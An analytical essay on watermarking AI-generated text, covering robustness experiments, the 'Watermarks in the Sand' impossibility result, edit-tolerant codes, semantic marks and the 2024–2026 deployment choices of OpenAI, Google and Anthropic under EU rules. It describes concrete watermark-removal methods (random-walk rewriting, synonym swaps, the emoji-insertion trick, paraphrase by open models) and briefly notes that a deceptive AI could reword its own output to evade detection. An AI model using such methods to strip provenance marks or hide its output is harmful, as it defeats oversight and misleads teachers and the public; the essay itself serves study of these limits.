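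Light editing also weakened SynthID's watermark. Its average score was 0.563 for marked text and 0.501 for unmarked text. Replacing up to 30 percent of the words with synonyms lowered the marked text's average to 0.510. That left 15 percent of the original gap, close to the calculated 17 percent for n-grams of five. The replacements also increased grammatical errors about tenfold. Deleting up to 10 percent of the tokens should have left around two-thirds of the gap, but only a fifth remained. For SynthID, a close relative of Aaronson's scheme, his claim that a mark survives a few deletions therefore holds only if "few" is read strictly.

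*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports a test of a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only some parts of the network. After Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had paraphrased the texts, the detector recognised 34.9 percent of those from one marked model and 57.0 percent of those from another. It also flagged at most 1.1 percent of unwatermarked texts paraphrased in the same way. The paraphrases were much closer in meaning to the originals than a second answer to the same prompt would have been. On the present evidence, Aaronson was broadly right about paraphrase in 2022, although some signal often remains.

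### The impossibility theorem

Failures of existing schemes do not rule out a better one. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, therefore asked whether any watermark could hold. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without making the text significantly worse. A weak watermark has to resist only specified changes, such as edits to a certain share of the words. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold:

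- The attacker can judge how well any text answers the prompt.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have some fixed chance of preserving quality, and a series of such changes, passing only through good texts, can lead from any good answer to any other.

The attacker starts with the marked text, makes a small change, keeps the result if it is at least as good as the original, and repeats. This is a random walk through the good answers. After enough steps, a number called the mixing time, the text no longer depends on where the walk began. Since the attacker's changes don't depend on the secret key, the final text is no more likely to trigger the detector than unmarked text.

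In the formal version, the detector has a false positive rate of ε, and each attempted change preserves quality with probability at least q. The attacker removes the watermark with a probability of about (1 − ε)/2, or about 45 percent if the false positive rate is 10 percent. The number of attempted changes is at most proportional to the mixing time divided by q. The probability includes a factor of one half because this version makes its assumptions only about texts of at least median quality. If the assumptions hold for nearly all texts, the probability rises to nearly 1 − ε, which is the most any attacker without the key could achieve.

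The attacker does not need to know which scheme the company uses. The theorem also covers more than paraphrase, because the new text does not have to mean the same as the old one. A student who wants to cheat, for example, is satisfied with any essay that would get the same grade. The theorem also goes beyond a March 2023 result by Sadasivan and colleagues, who proved limits on detecting unwatermarked AI text that is close to human writing.

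Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three schemes, using much weaker models to alter 200-token texts generated by Llama 2. The most relevant scheme, EXP, is distortion-free like Aaronson's. Its average detection score fell from 3.5 standard deviations to 0.7, and the other two also fell below the threshold for a 5 percent false positive rate. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the altered texts only slightly lower in quality. In the companion article *Watermarking in the Sand* (2023), Edelman, Zhang and Barak called the attack a "proof of concept" that worked neither perfectly nor very efficiently. They expected attackers to gain an advantage as models improve, because a more capable model is better at judging and altering text but no easier to watermark.

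### Doubts about the theorem

Two commenters on Aaronson's 2026 post questioned the second assumption. DavidM doubted that small changes can connect all good texts if no step may lower the quality. Alex Selby similarly said that some equally good versions may require a complete rewrite, so local changes would never find them. DavidM added that the assumption already contains most of the result, because someone who can draw freely from all the good answers can remove the watermark by drawing again.

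DavidM also objected that the attack could take too long. The theorem bounds the number of steps by the mixing time but places no limit on the mixing time, which could be proportional to the number of good texts. In the earlier example of 200 tokens with two equal options each, that number is 2^200, more steps than any computer could take. Zhang and colleagues call their attacker efficient because they assume that the walk mixes quickly. They defend the assumption by noting that a watermark also needs a large supply of good answers. That is true, but a model writes each answer from the beginning and never has to get from one to another by small changes, as the attacker does.

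Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) had already raised the first doubt in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, using *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* as examples of two good answers to a request for a story. Turning one into the other by small changes would probably produce a muddle of the two along the way, so good texts may be separated from each other by bad ones. The researchers also tested how quickly the walk mixes. They took two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them between 100 and 1,000 times, and asked language models which of the two the result came from. If the walk had mixed completely, the models could only have guessed, but they identified the right answer in all 4,555 tests.

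However, an attacker can succeed long before the walk has mixed, because any unmarked text will do. Harel-Canada and colleagues removed the mark in 26 percent of their attacks, counting a text as clean if its score was within the range of about 98 percent of unmarked texts. Human reviewers judged most of the cleaned texts worse than the originals, which reduced the success rate to 10 percent. The attacks relied on an automatic judge of quality, and the best one tested scored only 77 percent on a standard measure of accuracy against human verdicts. The study had ten reviewers, all volunteers. It also used small rewriting models, so attackers with the models of 2026 would probably do better.

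The doubts weaken the claim that every watermark must fail against an efficient attacker. They do little to defend Aaronson's scheme, because a paraphrasing AI can rewrite the whole text at once and does not need a series of small, harmless edits.

### Codes that tolerate edits

One way to help the watermark survive editing is to keep it in the tokens but add redundancy. An error-correcting code lets a receiver recover a message after some of its symbols have changed. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn devised pseudorandom codes, which are error-correcting codes whose codewords look random to anyone without the key. The server uses a codeword to guide its choice of tokens as far as the model's probabilities allow, and the detector looks for that codeword in the edited text. The earlier theorem by Christ, Gunn and Zamir guaranteed detection only if a long stretch of text survived unchanged. With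 the new codes, the watermark can survive changes to a constant fraction of the text, however long the text is.

How large that share can be depends on whether the edits are random or chosen by an attacker, and on how much entropy the text has. *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, by Mazor, Morgan and Pass, compares the constructions. A code by Golowich and Moitra survives deliberate edits to nearly all the tokens, but many tokens must have far more entropy than an even choice between two words. The watermark by Mazor and colleagues needs only one bit of entropy per token, the amount in such a choice, in a constant fraction of the tokens. It survives random substitutions of just under half the tokens. If an attacker chooses the edits, it is guaranteed to survive changes to only a small fraction of the tokens, and the proof rests on a newer and less standard cryptographic assumption.

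They also give a simple reason why no scheme can do much better when each token is equally likely to be either of two options. An attacker who changes up to half of the tokens can produce about half of all possible texts. If the detector flags all of these, it also flags about half of all random texts, and if it misses any, the attacker can remove the mark.

Random substitution is a reasonable model of someone who replaces words with synonyms here and there. A paraphrasing AI also merges and reorders sentences, and the guarantees for text with low entropy do not cover those changes.

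### Marks in the meaning

Semantic watermarks follow Miller's suggestion by tying the signal to the text's meaning. In 2026 Aaronson wrote that recent work of this kind seems to succeed and should make removal a lot harder, though it has no theoretical guarantees. Harel-Canada and colleagues had tested two such schemes, SIR and Adaptive. SIR chooses its green list based on the meaning of the preceding text, so replacing a word there with a synonym should make little difference. Adaptive also uses meaning, and it marks only high-entropy tokens. The table gives averages over seven ways of altering the text.

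| Scheme | Mark removed | Mark removed and quality kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary red and green lists | 24% | 10% |
| SIR | 44% | 17% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 4% |

The Adaptive watermark was the hardest to remove. Replacing single words never removed it, but repeatedly paraphrasing the whole document did in 45 percent of cases, including 18 percent where the text kept its quality. SIR, which uses the text's meaning, did worse than the ordinary lists, so using meaning is not enough by itself.

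Selby pointed out that Adaptive is only half semantic. The meaning of the earlier text determines which tokens the server favours, but the signal is still in the individual tokens, which local rewording can replace. In a fully semantic scheme, the server might draft several sentences and use a secret rule to choose among them by meaning. *AliMark* (2026), a sentence-level watermark of this general kind, is designed to resist paraphrase. Selby thought a fully semantic scheme could perhaps keep a strict bound on false positives, as Aaronson's does, but would need either more computing or a slight distortion of the model's probabilities.

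## Whether a removable watermark is worth deploying

Aaronson wanted OpenAI to deploy the watermark even though a determined user could remove it, because most misuses depended on hiding GPT's part in them. Besides students' essays, he mentioned propagandists who might flood every blog with on-topic comments supporting Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and people who might imitate someone's style to incriminate them. A tool that revealed GPT's part would make all these misuses harder.

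The argument leaves out misuse that does not depend on passing off a model's text as human writing. Someone who asks a model how to break into a computer network wants instructions that work, and does not care whether anyone can tell that a model wrote them.

A listener asked Aaronson whether competition would lead companies to drop safety measures that cost them money. He thought it might, but he pointed to robots.txt, a file in which website owners can ask search engines not to index their pages. The major search engines respect it, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want to look responsible. Watermarking might become a standard in the same way if OpenAI could show that it was cheap and did not hurt the text. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a watermark works against some of the company's own customers, whereas a search engine that obeys robots.txt gives up only a few pages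 that its users will rarely miss.

### Lazy students

The watermark came up in a 2023 LessWrong discussion of *RLHF could make GPTs’ thoughts hard to decipher*, which concerns whether language models might learn to hide messages in their output. Gwern Branwen, a well-known writer on AI, argued that a serious scheme needs a mark that outsiders can neither forge nor detect. Outsiders who can forge it can make any text look like the model's, and those who can detect it can regenerate or edit a text until the mark is gone. He argued that the mark must also survive ordinary changes such as spellchecking. Without these properties, he thought, Aaronson's scheme would be a toy for catching the laziest students, with no bearing on real AI safety.

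Another commenter, who was otherwise defending Aaronson's scheme, thought students could remove the watermark even if the scheme worked perfectly. A student could do this without a second AI, by asking GPT to put a random emoji between every two words of an essay and then deleting the emojis. The server uses the emojis as part of the input when it chooses each word, so once they are gone, the detector computes entirely different numbers.

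Aaronson's scheme partly meets Gwern's first two demands, since nobody can compute the detection score without the key. But if the company opens its detector to everyone, people can keep editing their text until the detector no longer flags it. Someone without the key can also forge a watermarked text by asking the model to rework a rival's essay and then circulating the marked version.

As the commenters said, a watermark offers little protection against an AI that wants to deceive people, since such an AI could reword its own output. But Reform alignment also covers ordinary harms, and the commenters underestimated the benefit of catching lazy students. Researchers at the University of Reading submitted answers written entirely by AI to real exams, and 94 percent escaped detection, according to CEPA, a policy institute. When examiners miss that many, a tool that catches only careless students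 would be a large improvement.

### Models that anyone can run

Aaronson's watermark is a wrapper around the network, so he could prove theorems about it without understanding the network. Jair, a commenter on the lecture, pointed out that anyone with GPT's code could leave the wrapper off. He asked whether OpenAI could train the watermark into the model's parameters, so that removing it would take more computing power than most bad actors have.

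Aaronson said in the lecture that his scheme relied on OpenAI controlling its own servers, and he asked what anyone would do if people could build their own models just as good as GPT. He pointed out that people were already using Stable Diffusion, an open image model, to make pictures that DALL-E refused to make. He thought many safety measures made sense only while a few responsible companies were years ahead of everyone else, and that without that lead such measures might be impossible unless governments stepped in.

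Alex Selby, commenting on Aaronson's 2026 post, pointed out that an open model only has to be good enough to reword GPT's text, not as good as GPT, and that there will be too many such models for anyone to control. An open model that writes poor essays can therefore still remove the watermark from a good GPT essay. Another commenter, Thomas Larsson, asked why users should accept a watermark at all when they could run a Chinese open model on their own computers.

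### Keeping a copy of everything

Aaronson thought OpenAI might have to search a log of GPT's output in high-stakes cases involving law enforcement, but he preferred the watermark for everyday use. He thought searching the log would put other users' privacy at risk, and that a match might not prove GPT had written the text. If GPT once listed the first hundred prime numbers, the log will contain that list, but so will many textbooks. A watermark detector would not attribute the list to GPT, because such a list carries almost no watermark signal.

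Tim McCormack proposed a more private version in August 2026. Anthropic would cut Claude's output into chunks and store only a digest of each, a short code computed from the text that does not reveal it. Anyone could then check whether a digest was in the database. Danylo Yakymenko replied that nothing would stop Anthropic from adding the digest of any text it liked, which is a fair objection to using the database as evidence. Changing one word also gives a chunk a different digest, so it no longer matches, and someone who guesses a passage correctly can still confirm that Claude wrote it for somebody. The 2023 tests found that a log search can tolerate paraphrase, but the company then has to keep something much closer to the full text.

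Instead of watermarking, a company could run its models on a suspicious text and see how well they predict it. Sean Goedecke, a software blogger, explained that this is a poor substitute because a person is far more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce its watermark, and running every model on every query would cost too much.

The Substack writer mvidmar reported in 2026 that a draft of the European Union's code of practice for marking AI content stated that no single technique was enough and called for metadata, watermarks and central logging or fingerprinting.

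### OpenAI's decision not to deploy

After the lecture, a student asked Aaronson to delay the watermark until May 2026, when he would have graduated. OpenAI took even longer.

In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's watermark and detector had been ready for about a year, but that the company was divided over releasing them. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* summarised the investigation. According to internal documents, the method was 99.9 percent effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. In one survey, nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark. In another, commissioned by OpenAI, people worldwide favoured a detection tool by four to one.

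The surveys are largely compatible. The public would like to know when text is machine-written, but a company that watermarks its text loses customers who want to hide their use of AI. Aaronson wrote in 2026 that OpenAI's leaders had worried mostly about users leaving for a competitor without a watermark. Each company had a reason to wait for the others, so the voluntary standard he had hoped for in 2022 was unlikely to start at OpenAI.

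OpenAI publicly gave other reasons in an updated blog post, covered in BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool*, that compared watermarks with classifiers and metadata. The company described its watermark as accurate but easy for bad actors to get around. For example, they could reword the text with another model, or use a version of the emoji trick by having ChatGPT insert a special character between words and then deleting it. OpenAI also worried that a watermark would stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. Aaronson had acknowledged the first problem in his 2022 lecture. The second is more serious, because people who use a model to polish or translate their own work have done nothing wrong, but their text would still be marked.

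### Google, California and the EU

Google put its watermark into Gemini anyway, and according to mvidmar, it was still the only company marking text in a public product by mid-2026. Mowshowitz called Google's detector public, but Aaronson wrote that Google had heavily restricted who could use it. Aaronson's account seems the better guide to what teachers could do, since his academic colleagues had been begging him for a way to check students' work. He sent them to Pangram, a commercial classifier that looks for traits typical of AI prose and needs no watermark key. One of his readers objected that Pangram had divided his wife's children's book into human and machine passages with no pattern he could see.

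Aaronson had hoped that California would require all companies to use watermarks, so that they would stop waiting for each other. The state's AI Transparency Act of 2024 covers images, video and audio but not text, and he did not know why it left out text.

The marking duty in the EU's AI Act covers text. It took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for older systems. According to the European Commission, it also binds companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output there, and the marks must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. Selby thought the EU was asking the impossible, and the paraphrasing experiments give him good reason to think so about robustness.

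Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply. Information Age reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had agreed to it by August. The code exempts texts of fewer than 200 tokens, as the United Nations University pointed out, so most of the blog comments that Aaronson worried about in 2022 would be exempt. Goedecke noted that the code will eventually require the companies to offer free detection to everyone in the EU.

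### Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic first disclosed its watermark in a help-desk article on 10 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026). Four days later it published a longer explanation, which credited Aaronson's 2022 proposal as the origin of the family of methods that includes SynthID. Anthropic gave the EU law as its reason, and Aaronson wrote, "Thanks, EU!" The company said it would mark text worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit the mark to one region.

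By December the watermark covered 19 Claude models, including many from before the August deadline. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six of the older models as exceptions, which may not carry the mark reliably if a user changes the temperature or either of two similar settings. Some developers can therefore avoid the watermark without editing the text.

Aaronson had understood in August that anyone would be able to check a text for Claude's watermark, but in December the detector was still in private preview. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, EU civil society groups and educational organisations could apply for access, as could some companies that need to check their own output. This is better for Aaronson's colleagues than the arrangement he described at Google, since their universities can at least apply.

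OpenAI followed more cautiously on 5 October with *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which called text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations. Over the following weeks, the company would start marking text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but only for users in the EU. Developers anywhere could turn on the watermark for some models, and approved researchers and expert organisations could apply to use the detector. OpenAI calls its method textGrain and plans to release it as open source.

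OpenAI also published test results, reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). With a target of one false positive in 100, the detector recognised about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95 percent of 400-token passages. It did much worse on mathematics, where the model has fewer words to choose from. Changing a quarter of the words reduced the detection rate to 17 percent.

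These figures are more useful than the 99.9 percent of 2024 because they include a false positive rate. Suppose a university checks 10,000 short essays, of which ChatGPT wrote 1,000 with the watermark on. If the students who cheated change nothing, the detector finds 800 of the ChatGPT essays and wrongly flags 90 of the other 9,000. If they all change a quarter of the words, it finds 170 and still wrongly flags 90, so about one accusation in three is false. Brookings, a think tank, has warned that even a 1 percent false positive rate is unlikely to be good enough for education. A university could require a much stronger signal, but then it would catch mainly long, lightly edited essays.

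### Does it help anyway?

Mowshowitz conceded that the worst people will remove the watermark and may then cite the clean result in their defence. He still expected it to help, because most people who pass off AI text as their own want to save effort. Anyone can already run an essay through the detector Pangram and revise it until it passes, but he observed that almost nobody does, and people get caught. Removing a watermark also shows that they knew they were cheating, and other detectors may still recognise the style. He counted it as a success if they remove the watermark by rewriting everything in their own words.

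His point about effort is plausible, but his evidence is weak. He sees only the people who get caught, because those who revised their text until it passed look like honest writers. Removing a watermark may also become easier. CREATe, a copyright research centre, reported that the developer Guillaume Meyer had released a tool that he says strips the watermark from Claude's text. Meyer said he did so because he disliked Anthropic's method, but students can use the tool too.

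Mowshowitz also told annoyed Claude users that switching to ChatGPT would not help, since its text would be marked too. OpenAI's decision in October made this wrong for most of the world. A student in Texas who switches from Claude to ChatGPT now gets unmarked text by default. OpenAI's leaders had feared this kind of switching in 2024.

Even if every company marked its text, a teacher would not know which detector to use. Selby noted that trying all of them makes a chance match more likely. With 20 independent detectors that each wrongly flag 1 percent of texts, about 18 percent of essays written by people would set off at least one. The companies could prevent this with stricter thresholds, but the detectors would then need longer texts. No threshold helps with a model that has no watermark, which Selby thought was the bigger problem. Because of such models, a negative result is almost no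 evidence that a person wrote the text.

A positive result can mislead too. Anthropic says that its detector cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, and that Claude's translations carry the mark because Claude chose every word. An essay that someone wrote in Portuguese and had Claude translate will therefore look the same to the detector as one Claude wrote. CEPA warned that employers and publishers may treat the mark as proof that a person did not do the work, even though it cannot show who did the thinking. Mowshowitz expected people to get used to this quickly. Until they do, such misreadings will mostly harm the second-language writers OpenAI was worried about.

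Some of Aaronson's readers feared surveillance. One asked whether Anthropic could use different keys to date a text or to find accounts that resell access to Claude, and Aaronson agreed that a watermark could hold the model's name, perhaps a timestamp, and a few more bits. Another, AlexT, predicted that companies would eventually add user IDs whatever they promise now. Anthropic says that its watermark contains nothing about the user. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the property that hides the mark from readers would also hide a separate key for each customer. With such keys, the company could trace people without much difficulty. It would have to try every customer's key, but the amount of text it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of keys.

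Yakymenko worried that large American companies would use watermarking rules to shut out competitors. Mowshowitz, who supports the watermark, acknowledged that the EU rule has no minimum size and could in theory apply to tiny open models. But the cost of the technology is unlikely to keep small firms out. Mahesh Balan, another of Aaronson's readers, pointed out that vLLM, a popular open program for running language models, already offers Aaronson's scheme as a command-line option.

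Balan's university, Claremont Graduate University, plans to use the option for programming assignments. Students will do them with a model that the university runs itself, and the watermark will show that their work came from that model and not from another. The students have no reason to remove the mark, since they need it to prove that they followed the rules.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have published figures on how much cheating, propaganda or impersonation their watermarks have caught or deterred. Google has used its mark the longest, but its test on 20 million responses measured whether users liked the text. OpenAI's detection rates come from passages it knew were marked. A study could measure deterrence by comparing similar courses with and without access to a detector. It would have to count the students who switched to an unmarked model as well as those who stopped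 using AI.
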